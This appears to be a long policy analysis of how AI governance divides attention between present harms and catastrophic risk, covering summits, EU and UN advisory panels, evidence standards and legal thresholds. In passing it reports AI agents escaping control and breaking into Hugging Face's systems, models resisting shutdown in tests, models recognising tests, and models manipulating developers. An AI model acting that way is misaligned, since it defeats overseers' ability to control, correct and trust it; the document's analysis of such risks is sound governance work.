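For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it and whether it would divert attention from present harms. They argue, for example, that ChatGPT's success explains the surge in investment better than warnings about extinction do, and that executives were already powerful. They also point out that California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 but signed others on deepfakes. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

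Uuk and coauthors make a strong case that causation is unproven, but some of their evidence is out of date, because California passed SB 53, which does address catastrophic risk, later in 2025. They also rely on Grunewald, and Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, one of the main organizations that critics accuse of causing the distraction. They concede that some distraction is possible. Cleaning biased and toxic material out of training data might be a priority for someone worried about current AI but nearly useless to someone worried about losing control of a future system. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't settle whether distraction occurs in lawmaking, because a company could gain influence over a law without changing how much the public worries about bias.

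Another interpretation is that the argument is a fight over status. People who campaign against police brutality often campaign against faked evidence too, so attention to one cause helps them get attention for the other. In AI, the best-known advocates of the two agendas are often different people who distrust each other. Passing a law to reduce extinction risk would suggest that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been right and Timnit Gebru wrong, and journalists might then call Yudkowsky about bias as well. Critics such as Gebru could therefore lose influence even if their issue received no less attention.

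This explains why the quarrel is so bitter, but it is partly a guess about motives. Critics who think the danger is imaginary have a simpler reason to call it a distraction, and they could do so without caring about anyone's status. For these critics, the real disagreement is over whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and counting headlines can't resolve that.

Some people who fear catastrophe argue that worries about AI usually complement each other, since learning one reason to fear a technology rarely makes another seem less frightening. Study 1 gives this some support. The same people accept that anyone with limited resources has to choose, and that some quick fixes for today's systems won't work on more powerful ones. Evidence that the public can hold both worries doesn't show that a committee can fund both, because a survey participant can rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, but a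 committee with $10 million can't give $9 million to each.

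## Who advises governments and whose knowledge counts

Officials usually ask for advice before dividing a budget between present AI harms and catastrophic risk, and their advisers influence which harms they hear about. Each camp has complained that governments were listening to the other. How much this matters depends on the advisers' powers. Some can force officials to consider an investigation, while others can only respond when asked.

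### The AI summits

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Two days before it began, more than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The signatories included human rights groups, trade union bodies, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* quotes their complaint that "the communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit". They also called civil society's involvement "selective and limited".

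The letter also complained that the summit's agenda concentrated on speculative risks instead of threats "in the here and now", according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). UNI Global Union, a trade union federation that signed the letter, reported that the signatories said the companies building the most advanced systems were trying to shape the rules for those systems. Inviting different people wouldn't necessarily have changed the agenda, since a host can invite a union official and still hold every session on biological weapons.

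At Bletchley, only governments could adopt the final declaration, which mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy as well as dangers from the most advanced AI. The governments also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety. Company executives had no vote on either decision, but unlike most of the letter's signatories, they had two days with the ministers who did.

Later hosts dropped "safety" from the summit's name. France held an AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, with sessions on jobs, culture and AI in the public interest, and India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. This time the complaints came from people worried about catastrophic risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Paris a "missed opportunity", the same phrase the 2023 signatories had used about Bletchley. He wanted the next summit to give more attention to AI's security risks,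 but also to economic disruption and to keeping democracies ahead. The UK government said it had refused to sign the Paris declaration partly because the text didn't deal adequately with national security.

Some safety advocates also complained that the New Delhi summit diluted their concerns. Indian officials used a broader idea of safety: the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to how well prepared institutions are, and he called for fair access to computing power and data. Under this broader idea, a patient whose medical instructions a chatbot mistranslates has a safety problem, and Bletchley's critics would recognize it as one, though someone worried about losing control of AI might see it as a different subject.

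The host's power over the agenda explains much of this pattern. But present-harm advocates gained little from the broader agenda in Paris, because the declaration created no legal duties and the US vice president argued there for less regulation.

### The EU's two advisory bodies

The EU offers a better test of how much influence an advisory seat gives, because its AI Act gives two advisory bodies different legal powers. The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, appointed both on June 1, 2026.

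The scientific panel has 60 experts, most of them academics. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, their expertise includes misuse, cyberattacks, testing what models can do and measuring computing power. Members include Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organization Apollo Research, but also the ethicist Judith Simon and the legal scholar Michèle Finck. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. In 2019, he and Stephen Cave argued that researchers should connect near-term and long-term concerns. Charlotte Stix, who co-wrote *Bridging the Gap*, is also a member.

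The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk. The implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires at least a simple majority to send one, which means 31 votes if all 60 members are counted. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. It must answer the alert even if it decides to do nothing.

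The advisory forum represents interest groups. It has 174 members from companies, universities and civil society, chosen from more than 700 applicants, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency and three standards bodies have permanent seats. The forum gives opinions on any aspect of the Act, including high-risk systems such as hiring software, but at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which represents national governments.

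| | EU scientific panel | EU advisory forum | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 174 | 40 |
| Who they are | Independent experts | Companies, academics and civil society | Independent experts from all regions |
| Main subject | General-purpose AI models | The whole AI Act | All non-military AI |
| Can it choose to raise a subject formally? | Yes, through an alert | It gives opinions on request | Yes, through a thematic brief |
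| Must an official respond by a deadline? | Yes, within two weeks of an alert | No | No |

If a member of the scientific panel learns that a new model gives useful help with making a pathogen, she can persuade her colleagues to send an alert, and the AI Office must then make a decision within two weeks. A forum member who learns that a popular hiring tool rejects women can raise it at a meeting, but the forum cannot send an equivalent alert.

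Two provisions of the Act narrow this gap. Once the relevant rules apply, the forum member can complain to a national authority, as can anyone else who believes that a company has broken the Act. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights, so the scientific panel could send an alert about a widely used chatbot that discriminates. Whether it would do so depends partly on whether enough members consider discrimination within their expertise.

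Civil society groups also object to their share of the forum. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by ECNL, a legal organization that supports civil society, counts 36 members from non-profits, or 21% of the total. If the forum decided by simple majority, these members would need 52 more votes to win. The count is only a rough guide to the balance of opinion, since a trade association can be a non-profit and many academics would side with civil society. In November the forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) identifies the non-commercial co-chair as Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group.

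The Commission weakened both bodies by delaying their appointment. ECNL says the forum missed important work in the first half of 2026, including guidelines on prohibited and high-risk systems and a package of amendments to the Act. The Commission had consulted civil society in other ways, including while experts drafted the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. But Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* argues that a permanent forum would have been more predictable and shown each group what the others were asking for.

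The scientific panel lost even more of its intended role. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until the Commission's full powers began in August 2026. Because the Commission didn't appoint the panel until June 2026, nobody could send an alert during the first ten of those twelve months.

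The panel held a special meeting on October 9, 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The panel may have encouraged this, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Since August the Commission hasn't needed an alert to investigate, so the alert is most useful when officials would prefer to ignore a problem.

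### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants, and no country may have more than two members. A United Nations meeting record shows that the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay against.

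The members chose Bengio, who is associated with catastrophic risk, and Maria Ressa, who is associated with present harms, as co-chairs. Ressa is a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who campaigns for press freedom and against disinformation. The panel also includes Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh.

The panel publishes an annual report, may write shorter thematic briefs and can update the Assembly up to twice a year. It can't set rules or recommend policies, and its mandate excludes military AI. Its main power is therefore choosing what to write about and when to publish.

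In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules as possible subjects for briefs. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) announced the first brief, which instead covered how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The panel released it on September 21, as world leaders were arriving in New York for the Assembly's most important week.

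The panel had good reason to cover the break-in first. It had promised to respond to pressing issues as they arose, and the break-in was recent evidence about a danger that people had mostly discussed in theory. The brief blamed neglected security practices and, more seriously, training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. But a brief on child safety would also have been timely. The July report cites an estimate that people had made sexual deepfakes of 1.2 million children in 11 countries. The panel can still publish a brief on that subject, but it has missed the week when its work was most likely to reach heads of government.

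Four days later, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Members must disclose such interests, but disclosure doesn't remove them. The ties don't show that any donor influenced the brief, and its findings were unflattering to OpenAI. The ties are more relevant to the argument that one side's money gives it better access, because a panel can criticize a company and still focus mostly on the risks its members' funders care about.

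The panel does give more countries a voice. Its July report cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI. People in those countries may care more about whether any panel member knows how they use AI than about which agenda has more seats.

### What each side accepts as evidence

Advisers who study catastrophic risk tend to rely on tests of what models can do and on forecasts, while those who study present harms tend to rely on audits, field studies and testimony from people affected by AI. Sociologists call a group's shared habits for deciding what counts as knowledge its "epistemic culture".

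The sociologist Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues applied this idea to AI safety in a 2024 paper. They argue that the activities that gave the safety community its influence, such as forums and prize competitions, reinforce one another. For example, a student might read an argument about AI takeover on a forum, win a prize for developing it, find a job through a career adviser from the same community and then cite the argument in a policy paper. At each stage, most of the people judging the argument may share its assumptions. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the community's moral convictions and factual claims have become hard to separate, so policymakers need to understand the community's culture to evaluate those claims.

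This is a reason for outsiders to check the claims, but it doesn't make them false. Every research field, including the one that studies algorithmic discrimination, trains newcomers and rewards work that interests its members. AI safety is unusual in how little of its work has been peer reviewed and how quickly it has gained influence over policy.

The UN panel's July report uses both kinds of evidence. The table gives an example of each from that report and a typical weakness of each.

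| Kind of evidence | Example in the UN panel's report | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months | Developers design many of the tests, and a model may recognize that it is in one |
| Forecast | Experts' median estimate is that AI will add about 1.2% a year to US productivity growth by 2030 | Nobody can check it until the date arrives |
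| Audit | Test accounts reportedly saw far more content supporting one presidential candidate than a rival | Outsiders lack the company's data, and the platform disputed the findings |
| Field study | In Türkiye, students who practiced math with an ordinary chatbot did worse when tested later | The result may not apply to other schools or newer systems |
| Testimony | A mother told the US Congress about a chatbot's conversations with her 14-year-old son before he killed himself | One case doesn't show how common the harm is |

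A panel can include all five kinds in one report because it doesn't have to rank them, but a regulator has to decide how much proof it needs before acting. If it acts only on documented injuries, a rejected job applicant's complaint may be enough to open a case, but a laboratory test in which a model resists being shut down will not. If it acts on any credible sign of a future disaster, the laboratory test may take priority. The first rule favors the agenda focused on present harms and the second favors the one focused on catastrophic risk, even though neither rule refers to those agendas.

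Both the UN panel and the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, and those that wait for proof may act too late. The dilemma fits catastrophic risk particularly well, because waiting for proof of extinction would be absurd. It fits discriminatory hiring less well, because researchers have documented the harm for years and applicants mainly need access to the system's records and a way to challenge the result. But some newer present harms also involve the dilemma. The UN panel found that people's use of chatbots for companionship and mental health advice had far outpaced the evidence on safety.

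The two sides' evidence has become more similar since the break-in at Hugging Face. Bengio emphasized that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Safety researchers can now investigate an event with a known victim, as auditors do when they investigate a biased hiring tool. They still need tests and forecasts to argue that more capable agents could cause far more damage.

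Both kinds of evidence leave out some people's experience. The UN panel says that studies of AI's effects come mainly from rich countries and English-language settings. It describes software that translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language with at least 7 million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Neither a capability test in English nor an audit of an American hospital would catch that error.

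### The dispute over Paul Christiano

A 2024 dispute at NIST, the US standards agency, was partly about what knowledge qualifies someone to run AI safety tests. In March, the news site VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to NIST's new US AI Safety Institute. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources, who said employees feared Christiano's ties to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One also said managers had rushed the appointment.

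In April, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety. Christiano had worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop the method of training chatbots with human feedback, and had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studied how to test models for dangerous abilities. He had publicly estimated a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people would die. The anonymous accounts don't establish how many employees objected or whether any were serious about leaving.

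Christiano's estimate can count for or against him. Many safety researchers consider it good practice to give a number, because it states a belief clearly enough for others to challenge. A scientist who works on measurement standards may doubt his judgment because no instrument could have produced the figure. A similar objection could arise if NIST put a prominent campaigner against facial recognition in charge of testing for bias. In either case, it would be more useful to ask whether other scientists could repeat the tests and get the same results.

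Christiano's assigned duties probably mattered more than his beliefs. The Commerce Department wanted him to test the most advanced models for abilities that could threaten national security, so a different head of AI safety would also have spent little time on biased hiring software. The same announcement named Rob Reich, a political theorist who works on ethics and technology, as a senior adviser, and Mark Latonero, who had written about AI and human rights, as head of international engagement. They brought other expertise to the institute but didn't change the purpose of Christiano's tests.

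### How the International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope

The International AI Safety Report, commissioned at Bletchley and chaired by Bengio, is the clearest example of mixed advisers and a narrower agenda. It summarizes research for governments but doesn't recommend policies. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what general-purpose AI can do. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

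Bengio gives two reasons for the change. Uncertainty is high at the frontier, so careful analysis is especially valuable there, and a narrower report complements other work, including the UN panel's.

After the change, more than half of the report's chapter on risks still covers subjects that many present-harm advocates would recognize as their own. Of its roughly 51 pages, 29 deal with scams and sexual deepfakes, manipulation, unreliable systems, jobs and threats to people's autonomy. Biological and chemical weapons and loss of control take up 15, and cyberattacks another 7. Discrimination loses more coverage under the new focus because it often involves ordinary software.

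The division of labor with the UN panel would be fair to both agendas if the panel covered the topics the safety report dropped, but the panel's July report covers them unevenly.

| Subject dropped in 2026 | What the UN panel's preliminary report covers |
|---|---|
| Bias | Short passages on discriminatory outcomes, and much more on languages and cultures that AI serves badly |
| Environmental impacts | Energy, water, emissions, minerals and electronic waste, with a warning that standard measurements are lacking |
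| Privacy | Surveillance, mass data collection and the intimate information people give to companion chatbots |
| Copyright | Passing mentions of legal clarity about training data and of how copyright law might adapt |

The panel has therefore taken up three of the four subjects, though on bias it says little about decisions such as hiring. This is partly because the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. Bengio and colleagues published their narrower edition in the same month that the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. They must have settled on the new scope before the panel had members or a program of work, so they could only hope that it would cover what they left out.

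The UN panel, however, also covers the safety report's subjects. Its July report includes loss of control, and its first brief is devoted to it. Together with the safety report, these gave governments three international assessments in 2026 that dealt with loss of control. Only the July report covered discrimination as a subject in its own right. Bengio leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the safety report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the panel. These connections should make it easier to coordinate the two reports in 2027.

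Governments have other sources of advice on some of these subjects. The UN panel cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, and no comparable body of official decisions exists on loss of control. This supports Bengio's view that a new scientific summary is more valuable for risks at the frontier. However, the safety report no longer has a section on privacy, so a minister who reads only that report may assume privacy is not one of AI's main risks.

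The scope narrowed even though critics were involved. The senior advisers include Alondra Nelson, who argued with Seth Lazar against a purely technical approach to safety, and Arvind Narayanan, a critic of AI hype. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who with Gyevnár later proposed critical bridging, was in the writing group. Bengio says the narrowing followed extensive consultation, so some of these people may have supported it.

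Even if they objected, the senior advisers could not have stopped the section on bias from being dropped. They reviewed a draft, and the writers incorporated comments "where appropriate". The writing team had full discretion over the content, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report. A senior adviser could correct a claim about deepfakes, but could restore the section on bias only if the people who had decided to drop it agreed.

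## Which harms set the legal and corporate thresholds

Lawmakers use thresholds to decide when a company's duties begin. A threshold is based on something officials can measure, such as the computing power used to train a model or the number of people it might kill. The choice of measure matters at least as much as the level, because a law with a threshold based on deaths won't cover a wrongly rejected job application, whether the threshold is 5 deaths or 500.

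### What each unit measures

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, is more than 10²⁵. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use a threshold of 10²⁶, ten times as high.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations needed to train a model is to multiply its number of weights by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by 6. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Its developer would have extra duties in the EU but none under the three state laws.

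A company can estimate compute before training starts, so its duties can begin before anyone gets hurt. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which rivaled some of the most advanced systems of early 2025 but, according to DeepSeek's statements, fell below the EU threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model on other grounds, including its number of users, but it has to choose to do so.

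A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (July 2025) noted that 10²⁵ captured every frontier model at the time. The experts who drafted the safety rules in the EU's code of practice had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed reviewing the threshold as a priority. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ in the following months.

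Raising the threshold would let officials concentrate on the most capable models, which suits the catastrophic-risk agenda. It would also exempt developers of somewhat older or smaller models from these duties, even if those models have millions of users and still produce discriminatory results.

Revenue thresholds, by contrast, reflect a company's ability to pay for compliance. SB 53 requires a written safety framework only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal bill that would exempt developers with $50 million or less in revenue from its main duties. A start-up that trained a dangerous model with investors' money could therefore have few or no duties.

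| Unit | Example | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations in the EU, 10²⁶ in three US states | New abilities of the largest models | Harm from small models or from wide use |
| Revenue | More than $500 million a year in SB 53 | Companies that can afford compliance | Dangerous models from companies that earn little |
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 50 people in one incident in SB 53 | Weapons and large attacks | Discrimination, and deaths that happen one at a time |
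| Property damage | More than $1 billion in one incident in SB 53 | Attacks on infrastructure | Lost jobs, privacy and dignity |
| Area of use | Hiring, credit and other high-risk uses in the EU AI Act | Unfair decisions in the listed areas | Harm from a general chatbot outside those areas |

### How discrimination left the EU's compulsory list

The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers of general-purpose AI models a recognized way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. For models with systemic risk, the code has to specify which risks a company must assess.

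The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) named four risks that every such company would have to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It moved discrimination from the compulsory list to a second list for "potential consideration", which also covered privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

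The second list was slightly less optional than critics said. The draft obliged a company to assess any other risk it could reasonably foresee, but only if the risk was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Existing models already produced racist and sexist answers, so a company could easily conclude that discrimination was not specific to such capabilities.

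The drafters took this test from the AI Act, which defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. They said some risks they had left off the compulsory list were serious, but that other parts of the Act, or laws on data protection and online platforms, dealt with them better.

Lazaro Cabrera and her coauthors answered that wide adoption creates systemic risk too. A new model with ordinary abilities could be only slightly more biased than a person, but if it answers questions for 100 million people, it reaches far more people than any single prejudiced manager could. The Act's definition partly supports this argument, since it refers to a significant impact on the EU market "due to their reach" or due to harm to fundamental rights, among other things.

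On March 25, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. They came from four party groups in the European Parliament and from the Spanish presidency, which had represented the member governments. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, wrote that making the assessment of risks to rights and democracy voluntary "was never the intention" of their agreement. They thought the drafters had confused the question of which models the rules cover with the question of which risks developers must assess. A model's capabilities help to determine whether the rules cover it, but the developer of a covered model must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to fundamental rights. Brando Benifei, the first signatory, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate might have contributed to the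 weaker draft.

Both readings have a basis in the text. The negotiators' letter quotes the part of the definition that lists fundamental rights but leaves out the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which are the best evidence for the drafters' reading. But an introductory passage of the Act gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks. Those examples would make little sense if a risk counted only when weaker models lacked it.

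Civil society groups sent their own letter. *Civil society's urgent warning*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, explains how the choice of risks would affect every later step. Outside assessors would examine only the risks that the company had identified, and businesses that build products on the model might learn nothing about the rest. A bank could then buy a chatbot whose developer had hired outside experts to test whether it helps people make nerve agents, but not how it treats customers with foreign names. The letter's signatories included The Future Society, which works largely on governing the most capable models, so support for including risks to rights came from groups with different priorities.

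Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) proposes moving three of the four risks on the compulsory list to the second list until a review two years later. It accepts cyberattacks as a concrete risk but argues that the evidence for the other three is too weak for small developers to show that they have tested properly. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* comments on the first draft had already warned that work on such categories might leave better-documented risks short of resources.

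Hugging Face described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, but then, in 2026, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's point about resources still applies, because a small developer that has to pay for four sets of tests may have no money left for a fifth.

### What the final Code changed

The Commission published the final Code on July 10, 2025. Its safety rules, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, kept the four compulsory risks but changed how companies must handle the others.

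| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks every company must assess | CBRN, cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control | The same four |
| Discrimination and other risks to rights | On a list for "potential consideration" | Among the examples a company must use to draw up its first list of risks |
| Condition for assessing them fully | Reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Specific to high-impact capabilities, with a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale |
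| Wide use of the model | Absent from the list of features that make a risk systemic | A contributing feature, but not an essential one |
| Deciding how much risk is acceptable | Formal risk levels required only for the four | Risk levels or other criteria for every systemic risk the company identifies |

Under the final Code, a company preparing to release a chatbot model must put possible risks to non-discrimination on its initial list. It must consider past incidents, information about similar models and anything relevant from the AI Office or the EU's scientific panel, then decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. If weaker models stereotype people in the same way, the company may decide that the risk isn't specific to those capabilities and stop there. Otherwise, it must analyze the risk, set criteria for accepting it and hold back the model if the risk is too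 high. The company must always go on to these later steps for biological weapons risks.

The negotiators therefore won a compulsory question about discrimination, but the full assessment still depends on the company's answer, which isn't always obvious. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. A company whose model showed the same pattern would struggle to claim that the prejudice was unrelated to advanced capabilities.

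Of the compulsory risks, harmful manipulation overlaps most with the present-harm agenda, but its definition was narrowed in the final text. The March draft explicitly included large-scale fraud. The July definition drops that phrase and focuses on manipulating large populations or important decision-makers, though it still mentions exploiting people because of protected characteristics, such as race or sex.

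In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the human rights group WITNESS calls the final text more balanced than earlier drafts but says that companies' interests still took priority over civil society's requests. Benifei told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that important provisions on fundamental rights had made it into the Code, but he and four other members of the Parliament complained that late changes had weakened risk assessment and public transparency. An industry group called the text too prescriptive.

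The Commission seems to think that the Act covers fundamental rights. When it gained full enforcement powers over these models in August 2026, it listed threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). That was a short public summary, so it doesn't show what officials would do if a company screened out discrimination at the first stage.

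### Counting deaths and dollars in US state laws

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

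New York's legislature originally set the harm threshold in the RAISE Act at 100 people, then amended the act to follow California's law more closely. The Future of Privacy Forum treats the three states' definitions as largely the same, and all of them require harm from a single incident.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Draft federal bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
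| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Must the harm come from a single incident? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation, counted daily |

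The single-incident condition excludes a lot of harm. If 60 people killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged them to in separate conversations, the total would exceed 50 deaths, but each incident would involve only one. The federal draft omits this condition, which might make it easier to count such deaths together. However, the draft would also displace state laws on model development for three years.

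An invented example shows how these limits work together. A small vendor sells hiring software to thousands of employers. The software misreads work histories and wrongly rejects a million applicants over two years, many of them women who took time off to raise children. The rejected applicants lose an average of $2,000 each in wages, or $2 billion in total. The software has 100 million weights and was trained on a billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

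| Threshold | Level | Invented hiring tool | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | 6 × 10¹⁷ operations | No |
| State and draft federal training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | 6 × 10¹⁷ operations | No |
| Draft federal revenue | More than $50 million | $40 million | No |
| SB 53 revenue for a safety framework | More than $500 million | $40 million | No |
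| SB 53 deaths and serious injuries | More than 50 in one incident | None | No |
| SB 53 property damage | More than $1 billion in one incident | $2 billion in lost wages over a million decisions | No |

The software falls short of the EU's compute threshold by a factor of about 17 million. The lost wages are twice SB 53's threshold for property damage, but they come from separate decisions and probably wouldn't count as property anyway. If the vendor had built its product on a leading chatbot, the chatbot's developer would have duties under SB 53, but unfair rejections would still not qualify as a catastrophic risk.

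The EU AI Act does cover this vendor in another way, by classifying hiring software as high-risk because of what employers use it for, regardless of the model's size or how many people it affects. The rules for such systems don't apply until December 2027, but they show that lawmakers can define a threshold that fits discrimination.

### What companies choose to track

AI companies also set thresholds for themselves. Their safety frameworks usually name a few dangerous capabilities and describe levels at which the company will add safeguards or delay a release.

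OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracks in April 2025. It kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and said it would handle persuasion by other means, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations.

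Persuasion matters to both agendas. A highly persuasive model could help a swindler empty pensioners' bank accounts or talk an engineer into switching off a safeguard. OpenAI's rules on political use address some of the present harms, but they do little about a model that manipulates its own developers. Dropping the persuasion category therefore removed some protection against both kinds of harm.

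The EU Code offsets part of this loss. OpenAI signed it, so it has to assess harmful manipulation for models it offers in the EU, even though its own framework doesn't track persuasion. Google also signed, and DeepMind made its change two months after the final Code. The Code may have prompted that change, but the dates alone don't prove it.

Companies have influenced the Code in return. The civil society letter quotes the drafters' defense that their approach would make compliance easy because many companies already used similar frameworks. The signatories objected that those frameworks were too narrow, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. If a regulator copies companies' existing lists of risks, the risks those companies ignored will probably stay outside the law.

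### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organizations have replaced established safety standards with weaker ones of their own. They call this "safety revisionism". Both work at the AI Now Institute, and their paper is mainly about AI in the armed forces and critical infrastructure.

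Khlaaf and Myers West start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished between estimating a risk and deciding whether to accept it. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should provide the estimate and leave the decision to institutions that answer to the public. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies now make both the estimate and the decision.

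Engineers who design safety equipment, such as an emergency shutdown system, usually work to a numerical target. The strictest of four standard levels allows at most one failure in every 10,000 times the equipment is needed, and the loosest allows one in 10. By contrast, Khlaaf and Myers West cite documents in which companies promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the phrase or setting a maximum acceptable probability.

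They also criticize how Google DeepMind's framework used the term "safety case". In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a target set in advance. DeepMind's framework used the safety case to help set the target, which lets the company influence the standard while arguing that its system meets it.

Starr's work also helps explain why advocates of the two agendas want different thresholds. Societal risk is the probability of an event that kills many people, while individual risk is the probability that a particular person will die in a given year. SB 53's limit of 50 people in one incident is based on societal risk. Suppose a medical chatbot has 10 million users and its bad advice kills 1,000 of them a year, one at a time. Each user's annual risk would be 1 in 10,000, the upper limit Starr proposed for nuclear power, but no incident would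 come close to 50 deaths.

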